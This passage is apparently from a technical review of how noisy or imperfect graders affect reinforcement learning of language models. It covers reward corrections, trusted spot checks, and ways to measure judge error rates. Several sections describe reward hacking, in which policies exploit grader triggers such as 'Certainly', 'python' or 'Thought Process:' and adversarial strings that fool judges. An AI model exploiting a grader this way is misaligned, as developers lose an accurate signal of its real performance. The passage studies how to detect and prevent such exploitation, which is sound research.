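Voting can't remove an error that every judge makes, and each extra vote requires another judge call. A developer can instead keep a single imperfect grader and either adjust the update to allow for its error rates, if they are known, or check a small share of the answers with a more reliable method.

### The backward correction

Random errors turn an intended reward r* into an average reward of FPR + J · r*. The backward correction solves this for r*, using the observed reward r:

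corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

Suppose the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 20%, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.14. Apart from rounding, the average rewards equal the intended ones, which are 1 for a right answer (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and 0 for a wrong answer (0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14).

Individual rewards become less reliable as J shrinks, because the correction widens the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers to 1/J. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, J is 0.1, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. The reward for a correct answer still averages 1, but each individual reward is 5 above or below that average.

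The correction multiplies the signal and the random variation by the same factor and adds no information about which answers are right, so training needs as many rollouts as before.

Subtracting the group average removes the FPR, so the correction only multiplies each advantage by 1/J. If the whole run uses one J and advantages aren't divided by σ, this is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by J. In the example, the learning rate rises by 43% and the penalty weakens by 30%. The correction can therefore undo the loss of final accuracy that noise causes under a KL penalty, but a developer could do the same by changing those two settings directly.

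### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight, which is FNR for an accepted answer and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. In the example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8:

- A right answer averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
- A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J.

On average, the update shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. The two weights always differ by 1, so a small J doesn't make them larger.

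The exact FNR matters less than this suggests. The forward correction weights each answer by its observed reward minus (1 − FNR), and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The method differs more from GRPO in how it treats individual groups. If the grader accepts one of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer a weight of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so the false acceptance dominates the update. With an FNR of 0.2, the forward correction gives them +0.2 and −0.8. If the grader rejects all eight, GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

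### Why GRPO can cancel the correction

Applying either correction to the rewards before GRPO standardises them has no effect, because both corrections only shift and rescale the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update, with a fixed scale in place of σ. They subtract the average of the other answers in the group for the backward correction, but subtract no group average for the forward correction.

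*Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces σ with an estimate of its value under clean grades. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that grading errors should have added. This estimate is poor in small groups. With an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 10% and one accepted answer out of eight, the estimated variance is an impossible −0.09. The method then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root can make the advantages very large. The single accepted answer in such a group is often a false positive.

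### Estimating the FNR from appeals

Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by rechecking a random 10% of the checker's rejected answers at each update. They use TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues built to recover right answers. Suppose the checker rejects 400 answers and accepts 100. If TinyV accepts 5 of the 40 it rechecks, about 50 of the 400 rejections should be false, and the estimated FNR is 50 / (50 + 100), or 33%. They average this with earlier estimates, so the result can follow changes in the policy.

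The formula assumes that TinyV and the checker never accept wrong answers. Suppose the policy gives 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and the checker rejects 30 of the right answers and all the wrong ones. The true FNR is 10%. If TinyV accepts those 30 right answers and 70 of the wrong ones (10%), the estimated FNR is 100 / (100 + 270), or 27%.

### Results with planted errors

*Noise-corrected GRPO* tests the backward correction by flipping individual rewards at known rates. The table gives accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) for the first two models and on harder problems (MATH) for the others.

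| Model | FPR, FNR | J | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

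The correction helped in all 16 settings tested. At J = 0.1, it recovered less than a third of the loss.

Llama-3.2-1B scored 5.4 points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularisation, which helps a model do better on new problems. But the correction only restores the average update that clean rewards would give, so about half of the 11.2-point gain must come from something else, possibly chance.

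The paper's tests with ordinary GRPO give a rough idea of how much scores differ by chance. One variant corrects the rewards but then divides by their standard deviation, so it should produce the same advantages as no correction. Its scores still differed from the uncorrected ones by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points. The full correction gained 2.2, 2.8 and 2.7 points in the same three settings. The paper presents the 3.7-point drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, although by its own algebra the drop should be due to chance.

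Cai and colleagues planted errors with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, and report that both corrections brought the average on six mathematics tests close to the result with clean rewards. Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. With the two corrections, the scores after training were 73.8% and 74.2%. The 30-point loss is far larger than would be expected with a J of 0.7, so the uncorrected run was probably unstable. The corrected runs also omitted the division by σ, which may have prevented this instability regardless of the error rates.

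### Results with real graders

To estimate the error rates of real graders, *Noise-corrected GRPO* holds out 20% of the training problems and corrupts half of their correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. The next table shows accuracy before and after adding the correction to Dr. GRPO. The first two graders marked GSM8K answers, and the third marked programs.

| Reward model | FPR | FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
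|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

On GSM8K, both policies did worse with the grader that had the higher J. This may be because altered numbers are easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, which would make the measured FPRs too low. The estimate of J also has sampling error. With 747 right and 747 wrong answers, the paper's bound puts the estimate within 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. These errors do little harm to the correction, since a wrong J changes only the size of the update.

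Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule-based checker, a judge, or the checker with appeals. In the last two columns, answers that won an appeal also got the reward. Each score is an average over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Checker | Judge | Checker and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
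| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Models trained with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than those trained with the checker alone. When the models had eight attempts at each problem, the correction beat the checker alone on only two of the four models. Appeals to TinyV without the correction lowered the scores of three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted wrong answers.

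It is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the FNR. In a test with planted errors and a true FNR of 20%, the forward correction gave nearly the same result for any assumed FNR from 10% to 30%. This fits the algebra, in which the FNR only sets a constant. A run with an arbitrary constant and no division by σ would show whether the appeals contribute anything beyond the answers they recover.

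### When errors depend on more than correctness

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption. Their grader accepted 20% of wrong answers, but rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals. They used a hash of the problem and the answer to determine each error, so the same answer to a problem always got the same grade. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction.

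J was positive for both kinds of format in this test (0.75 and 0.35), and no phrase or format made a wrong answer more likely to pass. Exploitable errors are harder to correct. Suppose a grader accepts every answer containing "Certainly". A wrong answer with that word gets the same observed reward as a right one, so any correction based only on the verdict and overall error rates will also give them the same reward.

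Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on the covariance between the grader's errors and the update each answer produces. They recommend improving the grader as well as correcting the update if a developer can predict the grader's verdicts from superficial features that the policy controls.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar failure. If the key lists the policy's most common mistake, J is negative on that problem, but the correction uses the overall J for the dataset. With an overall J of 0.7, the backward correction makes the push towards the wrong answer 43% stronger. Modified versions of GRPO did not help with such keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments either. To reverse the push, a developer would need J for each problem, which they can measure only with trusted verdicts on answers to that problem.

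### Replacing some grades with trusted ones

An error-free grader may be too slow or expensive to use on every answer, but it can check a random share of them. The share needed depends on what the policy has learned to exploit.

If the trigger doesn't affect accuracy, as with "Certainly", training reaches a plateau because the grader eventually accepts every answer. If the trusted grader then rechecks a random share c of the answers, the combined grader accepts every right answer and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones, so J is c. In theory, rechecking any positive share therefore delays training instead of letting it plateau.

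The delay is shorter if the trusted grader checks whole groups. By a rough calculation for updates without division by σ, when half the answers are right, training needs about nine times as many rollouts as with error-free grading if the grader checks 20% of individual answers. It needs only five times as many if the grader checks every answer in 20% of the groups, because the answers within each unchecked group all get the same reward and add no noise.

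Preventing a collapse takes more checks. Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger no longer caused a full collapse when it worked only 80% of the time, and the models ignored it when it worked half the time. A trusted grader that rechecked 20% or 50% of the answers, respectively, would have the same effects.

The group of eight may show why. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and the faulty grader also accepts one wrong answer because of its trigger. The table gives the average advantages at different checking rates.

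| Share of groups checked | Right answers | Wrong answer with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| 20% | +1.38 | +0.92 |
| 50% | +1.51 | +0.36 |
| 69% | +1.59 | 0 |

At 20%, the trigger still spreads, but more slowly than the right answers. The checks have to start before it takes over, because if all eight answers in a group contain "python" and are wrong, checking two at random lowers the reward for only those two, and the effect averages out to zero over many groups.

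Weighting the checks more heavily would remove the trigger's advantage at any rate of checking. Cai and colleagues divide by the sampling rate to count false rejections, and the same idea works for individual rewards. If the trusted grader checks 20% of answers, a false acceptance it catches gets a reward of 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, and one it doesn't check keeps its reward of 1. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, whatever caused the error. This method makes the rewards vary more, and the update must not divide by σ. None of the training studies covered here tested it.

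A developer who only wants to detect exploitation needs far fewer checks. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 128,000 rollouts each. Rechecking 20% of the rollouts in a run would take 25,600 trusted grades, while sampling 59 accepted answers every 25 steps would take 1,180.

### Skipping doubtful updates

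A smaller update in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, therefore decide first whether to use an update at all, and only then how large it should be. Their method sorts proposed updates by a confidence score:

- It accepts those with a high score.
- It appeals those with a middling score to a second verifier, and uses them only if that verifier agrees with enough confidence.
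- It discards the rest.

To choose the thresholds, Hu and colleagues run several candidate settings on a held-out set and record every decision before looking at the correct labels. They then pick the setting that keeps the most updates while keeping a statistical bound on the share of harmful ones below a limit. If no setting qualifies, the method discards all updates. A change in the policy's outputs or in the verifier requires a new calibration.

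In one experiment, Qwen3.5-0.8B was trained on GSM8K with a limit of 8%. The method kept 41% of the updates. Of these, 7.0% pointed the wrong way, compared with about 9.6% in a random selection of the same size. The model reached 74.1% accuracy, and verification required 16% more resources. Across several kinds of planted error, the guarantee held in 57 of 60 runs.

This method is inefficient for random errors. If the harmful updates were random reversals, reducing them from 9.6% to 7.0% would raise J from 0.81 to 0.86 and cut the rollouts needed by about 12%, but discarding 59% of the updates means generating 2.4 times as many rollouts. The method makes more sense if the discarded updates contain errors that the policy could exploit.

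Proving that the limit holds can also take many trusted labels. By the paper's formula, certifying a rate of 7.0% against a limit of 8% at this coverage with 95% confidence takes about 113,000 labelled updates, even with one candidate setting. A method that reached 4% would need about 7,500.

### Cost and gain

| Method | Extra grading | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | labelled answers to 20% of training problems | +2.3 to +6.7 points in mathematics, +0.1 to +1.5 in code |
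| Forward correction with appeals | TinyV on about 9% of rollouts | +1.4 to +2.4 points over the checker |
| TinyV on every rejection | about 6% more training time | +2.7 and +2.8 points over the checker |
| Skipping doubtful updates | 16% more verification, 59% of updates discarded | harmful updates cut from 9.6% to 7.0% |

The table can't rank the methods because their gains were measured on different models and tests. Running TinyV on every rejection already costs little, so estimating the false negative rate from a sample saves little money. The backward correction takes little extra work if a labelled set already exists, but a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty are worth trying first.

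Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. The corrections have mostly been tested on random flips and false rejections. A developer who suspects an exploitable error would do better to spend money on trusted checks of accepted answers.

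## Error rates of real graders compared with what training tolerates

Trusted checks cost money, so a developer needs to know how often the grader is wrong before paying for them. Developers can seldom learn this from published figures, because researchers measure graders on different answers, against different references and in different units. A nearly useless grader can also get a score that sounds high.

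### Judges compared with experts

The most direct comparison with human markers comes from school mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from students, 16 to each of 14 problems. Experts scored every answer step by step against a marking scheme, and four judges scored the same answers with the reference solution and the scheme in their prompts. The judges also scored 224 answers written by language models to the same problems, which experts had marked in the same way.

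| Judge | Same score as expert, students | Same score as expert, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second expert regraded 50 of the student answers and gave the same score to 82% of them. The other nine scores each differed by one point. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the agreement is wide, from about 69% to 90%, but every judge's agreement on student answers was well below that range.

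A policy's rollouts resemble the model-written answers more than the students' answers, so the higher figures matter more for training. The second expert checked only student answers, and experts may agree with one another at a different rate on model-written ones.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling. If two experts each give the correct score 90.6% of the time and seldom make the same mistake, they agree about 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the correct score would agree with either expert about 91% of the time.

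Mao and colleagues also looked at the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by two points or more. In 26 of them, the model's penalty for an error differed from the expert's, often because it gave partial credit after a calculation error where the marking scheme gave none. In 20 it was too lenient about logical gaps, and in the other 18 it misjudged answers with an unusual layout or skipped steps. Leniency about gaps raises the scores only of answers that have them, so GRPO doesn't cancel it.

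Outside mathematics, graders are often checked against another model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their medical judges with a panel of three models rather than with physicians, so their figures have no human ceiling for comparison. A judge that shares the panel's mistakes would also appear more accurate than it is.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that measured 18 rubric judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that an answer meets and on criteria that it doesn't. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, the judges' scores ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Gupta and Joshi also report that rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, compared with 86% to 93% in mathematics.

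### Why the usual measures are not comparable

The table gives four measures of the earlier grader, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at different shares of right answers. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between the grader and the reference beyond what chance would produce, given how often each accepts an answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Right answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | F1 | J |
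|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The grader's error rates on right and wrong answers are the same in every row, but kappa nearly halves at either extreme, and F1 doubles between the first row and the last. Percent agreement stays at 90% only because the two error rates happen to be equal.

The reverse problem is more serious, because a good grader and a poor one can have the same F1. Suppose a judge has an F1 of 0.80 and accepts 95% of correct answers (its recall). Its J is 0.77 if 30% of the answers are correct, 0.53 if half are, and only 0.16 if 65% are. Calculating J from F1 and recall therefore also requires the share of correct answers.

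Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem, but the figure depends on the scoring rule. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) sampled several answers to each question from one model and kept only the questions that got both right and wrong answers. Its 350 pairs therefore resemble the comparisons that GRPO makes within a group. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as a mistake if the judge contradicts itself or declares a tie both times. If a judge never ties and its two verdicts are independent, it scores 25% by guessing and 64% if it has an 80% chance of being right in each order. If each pair were shown only once, those scores would be 50% and 80%.

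Even one judge's accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a 27B judge's accuracy at 73.5%, 78.0%, 85.2% and 89.1% on four benchmarks. A reward model trained on human preferences was more accurate than the judge on two of them and less accurate on the other two, so a developer's choice between the graders could depend on which benchmark they used.

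### Converting error rates into J

Youden's index (J) depends on the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (the false positive rate, or FPR) and the share of right answers that it rejects (the false negative rate, or FNR). Some papers instead report each kind of error as a share of all verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak medical judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts and, according to Gupta and Joshi, wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. If half the criteria deserved credit, the FPR was 20.6%, the FNR was 13.6% and J was 0.66. If four-fifths deserved it, the FPR was 51.5%, the FNR was 8.5% and J was 0.40.

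The same question arises with a frequently quoted pair of figures. Gupta and Joshi, citing Cai and colleagues, write that a language-model judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. Cai and colleagues define both rates as conditional, so J should be 0.50.

The wording could also describe shares of all verdicts, but that is hard to believe, because the judge would then have graded only 50.2% of answers correctly and J could not have exceeded 0.04, whatever share of the answers was correct.

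The MATH-500 figures in the next table are therefore conditional. For the rubric judges, J is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The decision model is the judge from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, and a probability above 0.5 counts as acceptance.

| Grader | Answers graded | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Best of 18 rubric judges | harder half of disputed criteria | – | – | 0.70 |
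| AceMath-7B-RM | right answers and altered copies | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| 27B decision model | a policy's answers to hard problems | 9–10% | 35% | 0.55 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Worst of 18 rubric judges | harder half of disputed criteria | – | – | 0.11 |

The table can't be used to rank these graders, because they were tested on answers of differing difficulty. The rubric judges were tested on criteria chosen because they were hard, and AceMath-7B-RM was tested on wrong answers with planted changes instead of a policy's own mistakes. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the source of the AceMath figures, also defines its error rates as conditional.

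Real graders' errors are not random, so results from training with these graders are the better guide to whether they are good enough. If the errors were random, most of these graders would be. By the 1/J² estimate, training with a J between 0.50 and 0.59 would take about three to four times as many rollouts as training with a perfect grader, and Qwen models in the flip experiments kept most of their gains at lower values of J.

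### Policies trained with real graders

Plesner and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with a judge that read the program and the unit tests and predicted which tests would pass, instead of running them. The table shows how much of the gain from error-free grading their runs and those of Agnihotri and Kapoor achieved. The programming scores are each run's best, and the mathematics scores come from the end of training.

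| Grader | Task | Untrained | Error-free grades or answer key | This grader | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B judge | programming | 48.7 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93% |
| 4B judge | programming | 48.7 | 90.0 | 70.4 | 53% |
| 27B decision model | mathematics | 72.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 98% |
| Ordinary 27B judge | mathematics | 72.2 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 70% |
| 27B decision model | hard mathematics | 72.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 61% |

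The policy trained with the 4B judge reached its best score at step 39 and had fallen to 65.2 by the end, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Its best score was lower than the average best score of 81.7 in the runs that reversed a random 40% of groups (J = 0.2).

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the test results that should pass, so false rejections don't explain the difference. The 4B judge had lower precision, with an F1 between 0.72 and 0.85 over the run, but the weaker policy trained with it may account for some of that. Plesner and colleagues don't report the false positive rate, so J is unknown for both judges.

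Replacing the tests with a judge lost very little of the gain in one run and nearly half of it in the other. These runs can't establish which property of the judge made the difference, because each judge had only one run and the reward for answers without code changed between versions of the training software. The records don't show which version each judge run used.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test of judge accuracy from the VerifyBench study. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers in the accuracy test were right, these accuracies correspond to a J of 0.62 and 0.84.

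On that reading, the result contradicts the theory of random errors, under which any J above zero should help. The judges' errors may have been exploitable, or J may have been much lower on the policy's answers than on the test. General-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy on VerifyBench's harder questions, which supports the second possibility. If only a fifth of the answers were right, a judge that rejected everything would score 80%, so 81% accuracy could mean very little. The gap between the two figures is also too wide for them to serve as a threshold.

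### A judge that nearly matched the answer key

The best result comes from a judge that was never given the reference answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor attached a new output layer to a 27B Qwen model so that it gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question instead of writing text. The reward is the probability the model gives, after reading a problem and an answer, that the final answer is correct. The software runs each question with its two options in both orders and averages the results, which cancels order bias.

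It then calibrates the probability so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. The calibration has two parameters, which the researchers fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept fixed during training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and no division by σ. With the judge's grades, it reached 76.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards, so most of the gain depended on the grades. The 95% interval for the difference between the judge and the answer key runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so the judge might still be a point or more worse.

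The average reward also stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign that the policy was learning to inflate it. An ordinary judge that used the same 27B model and prompt, but took its probabilities from the next token, undervalued answers by 9 to 13 points. The policy trained with that judge scored 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

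The conditions were favorable, since the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy and the policy already solved 72% of the test problems before training. Each reward had only one run, and evaluating the same model twice gave scores almost a point apart. The researchers' company also built the judge.

The advantage shrank on the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed. In this 50-step experiment, the judge's reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy reached 74.1% with the judge's reward and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were, so its calibration on easier problems did not carry over. Training accuracy was still rising at the end, so it is unclear whether the policy trained with the judge would have caught up in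 a longer run.

Other judges have given worse results. Cai and colleagues found that training on a judge's rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

### How a grader with a good J can fail in training

A higher J does not guarantee a better policy, as the grade-school mathematics results in *Noise-corrected GRPO* showed. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

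One reason is that J is measured on the answers in the test sample, and training changes the policy's answers. A judge's largest errors may be on answers that an untrained policy almost never gives. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and generic opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. On such answers, J can't exceed 0.19 for Llama or 0.33 for Qwen, however well they grade ordinary solutions. In a training run with a judge of this kind, 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:".

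A sample of 300 wrong answers has only a 26% chance of including a trigger that appears in one wrong answer in a thousand. If half the rollouts were wrong, a training run of 100 steps with 256 rollouts each would contain about 13 examples, even if the trigger never became more common. Each example could earn a high advantage.

Another reason is that J depends on the threshold the developer sets for accepting an answer, while training may use the score itself. On the hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had a J of about 0.55 at a threshold of 0.5, but the policy's rewards, which included partial credit, averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. Without division by σ, the expected signal depends on that gap of 0.32, not on J. Graded rewards can also vary less than yes-or-no verdicts, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself mean slower learning.

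Pooling answers to different prompts can also make a grader look better than it is. Agnihotri and Kapoor report a pooled AUROC of 0.956, which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Many of those comparisons are between an answer to an easy problem and an answer to a hard one, whereas GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. Within groups of eight that contained a single right answer, the judge gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The judge was therefore useful here, but much less reliable than one would expect from the pooled AUROC.

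The same judge had an AUROC of 0.877 on a benchmark of other models' mathematics answers and 0.89 on its policy's answers to hard problems. A developer can't tell whether a benchmark figure is too high or too low for a particular policy and set of prompts without measuring the grader on the answers it will grade.

### Assessing one grader

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts in mathematics. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow from the evidence above and the reporting protocol Gupta and Joshi recommend.

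Before training, the policy answers 100 training prompts eight times each. People label all 800 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second person relabels some of them to show how reliable the labels are, because label errors look like grader errors. If half the answers are right and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect grader would have a measured J of 0.90.

The labels show 320 right answers and 480 wrong ones. The judge accepts 288 of the right answers and 96 of the wrong ones:

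- The FNR is 32 / 320, or 10%.
- The FPR is 96 / 480, or 20%.
- J is 0.70, which corresponds to a ranking accuracy of 85% if J is the same on every prompt.
- Raw accuracy is 84%.

The developer should also calculate ranking accuracy directly from the right–wrong pairs within each prompt, averaging within each prompt before averaging across prompts. Otherwise, evenly split prompts would dominate the result, because four right answers and four wrong ones make 16 pairs, while one right answer and seven wrong ones make only seven.

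If the 800 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for J would run from 0.65 to 0.75. If errors on the same prompt were as closely correlated as Xin found for rule-based checkers, the interval would be roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The developer can account for this correlation without assuming its size by drawing 100 prompts at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculating J from all the answers to those prompts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

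Labelling two answers to each of 400 prompts would take the same number of labels and narrow the interval to about 0.64 to 0.76. But it would provide at most 400 right–wrong pairs, because a prompt whose answers are both right or both wrong provides none. The better design depends on whether the developer needs a precise estimate of error rates or of ranking accuracy.

The next step is to divide the answers by kind of question.

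| Kind of question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 190 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Expression | 78 of 90 | 20 of 198 | 13% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Proof | 20 of 30 | 56 of 82 | 33% | 68% | −0.02 |

The judge grades numbers and expressions well but may be useless for proofs, a problem that the overall J of 0.70 does not show. The interval for J on proofs runs from −0.21 to +0.18 if the verdicts are treated as independent, and it is probably too narrow because the answers come from only 14 prompts. The developer could label more proofs to measure the judge's accuracy on them, or leave proofs out of training until a better grader is available.

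The judge also needs testing on answers that the policy does not yet produce, such as blank answers, single symbols, stock opening phrases and confident solutions that stop before the end. All of these are wrong, so every acceptance is a false positive. Training a judge on such examples reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, it cut the average number per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

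The exact version and settings of the grader belong in the record too. Gupta and Joshi found that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Updating a checker can therefore change its error rates as much as replacing it.

Suppose the developer leaves out the proofs, starts training, and labels a new sample of 800 answers at step 100. For a fair comparison, the starting column below comes from a separate sample of 800 answers without proofs, taken before training.

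| | Before training | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 320 (40%) | 480 (60%) |
| Average reward | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| FNR | 10% | 5% |
| FPR | 10% | 30% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 85% |

The policy has improved, but the judge's false positive rate has tripled. The judge's raw accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, partly because it now rejects fewer right answers and partly because there are fewer wrong answers to accept. The average reward was 2 points above the policy's true accuracy before training and is now 9 points above it.

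The developer then reads the 96 wrong answers that the judge accepted at step 100 and notices that many contain the phrase "as required". The phrase appears in 70 of the 320 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 63 of those, or 90%. It accepts 33 of the other 250, or 13%, which is close to the rate before training, so most of the increase comes from answers with that phrase.

The developer can check whether the phrase causes the acceptances by deleting it from the 70 answers and running the judge again. If most of the verdicts change to rejections, the policy has found an exploitable error. If they don't, the answers probably share another weakness that the judge misses.
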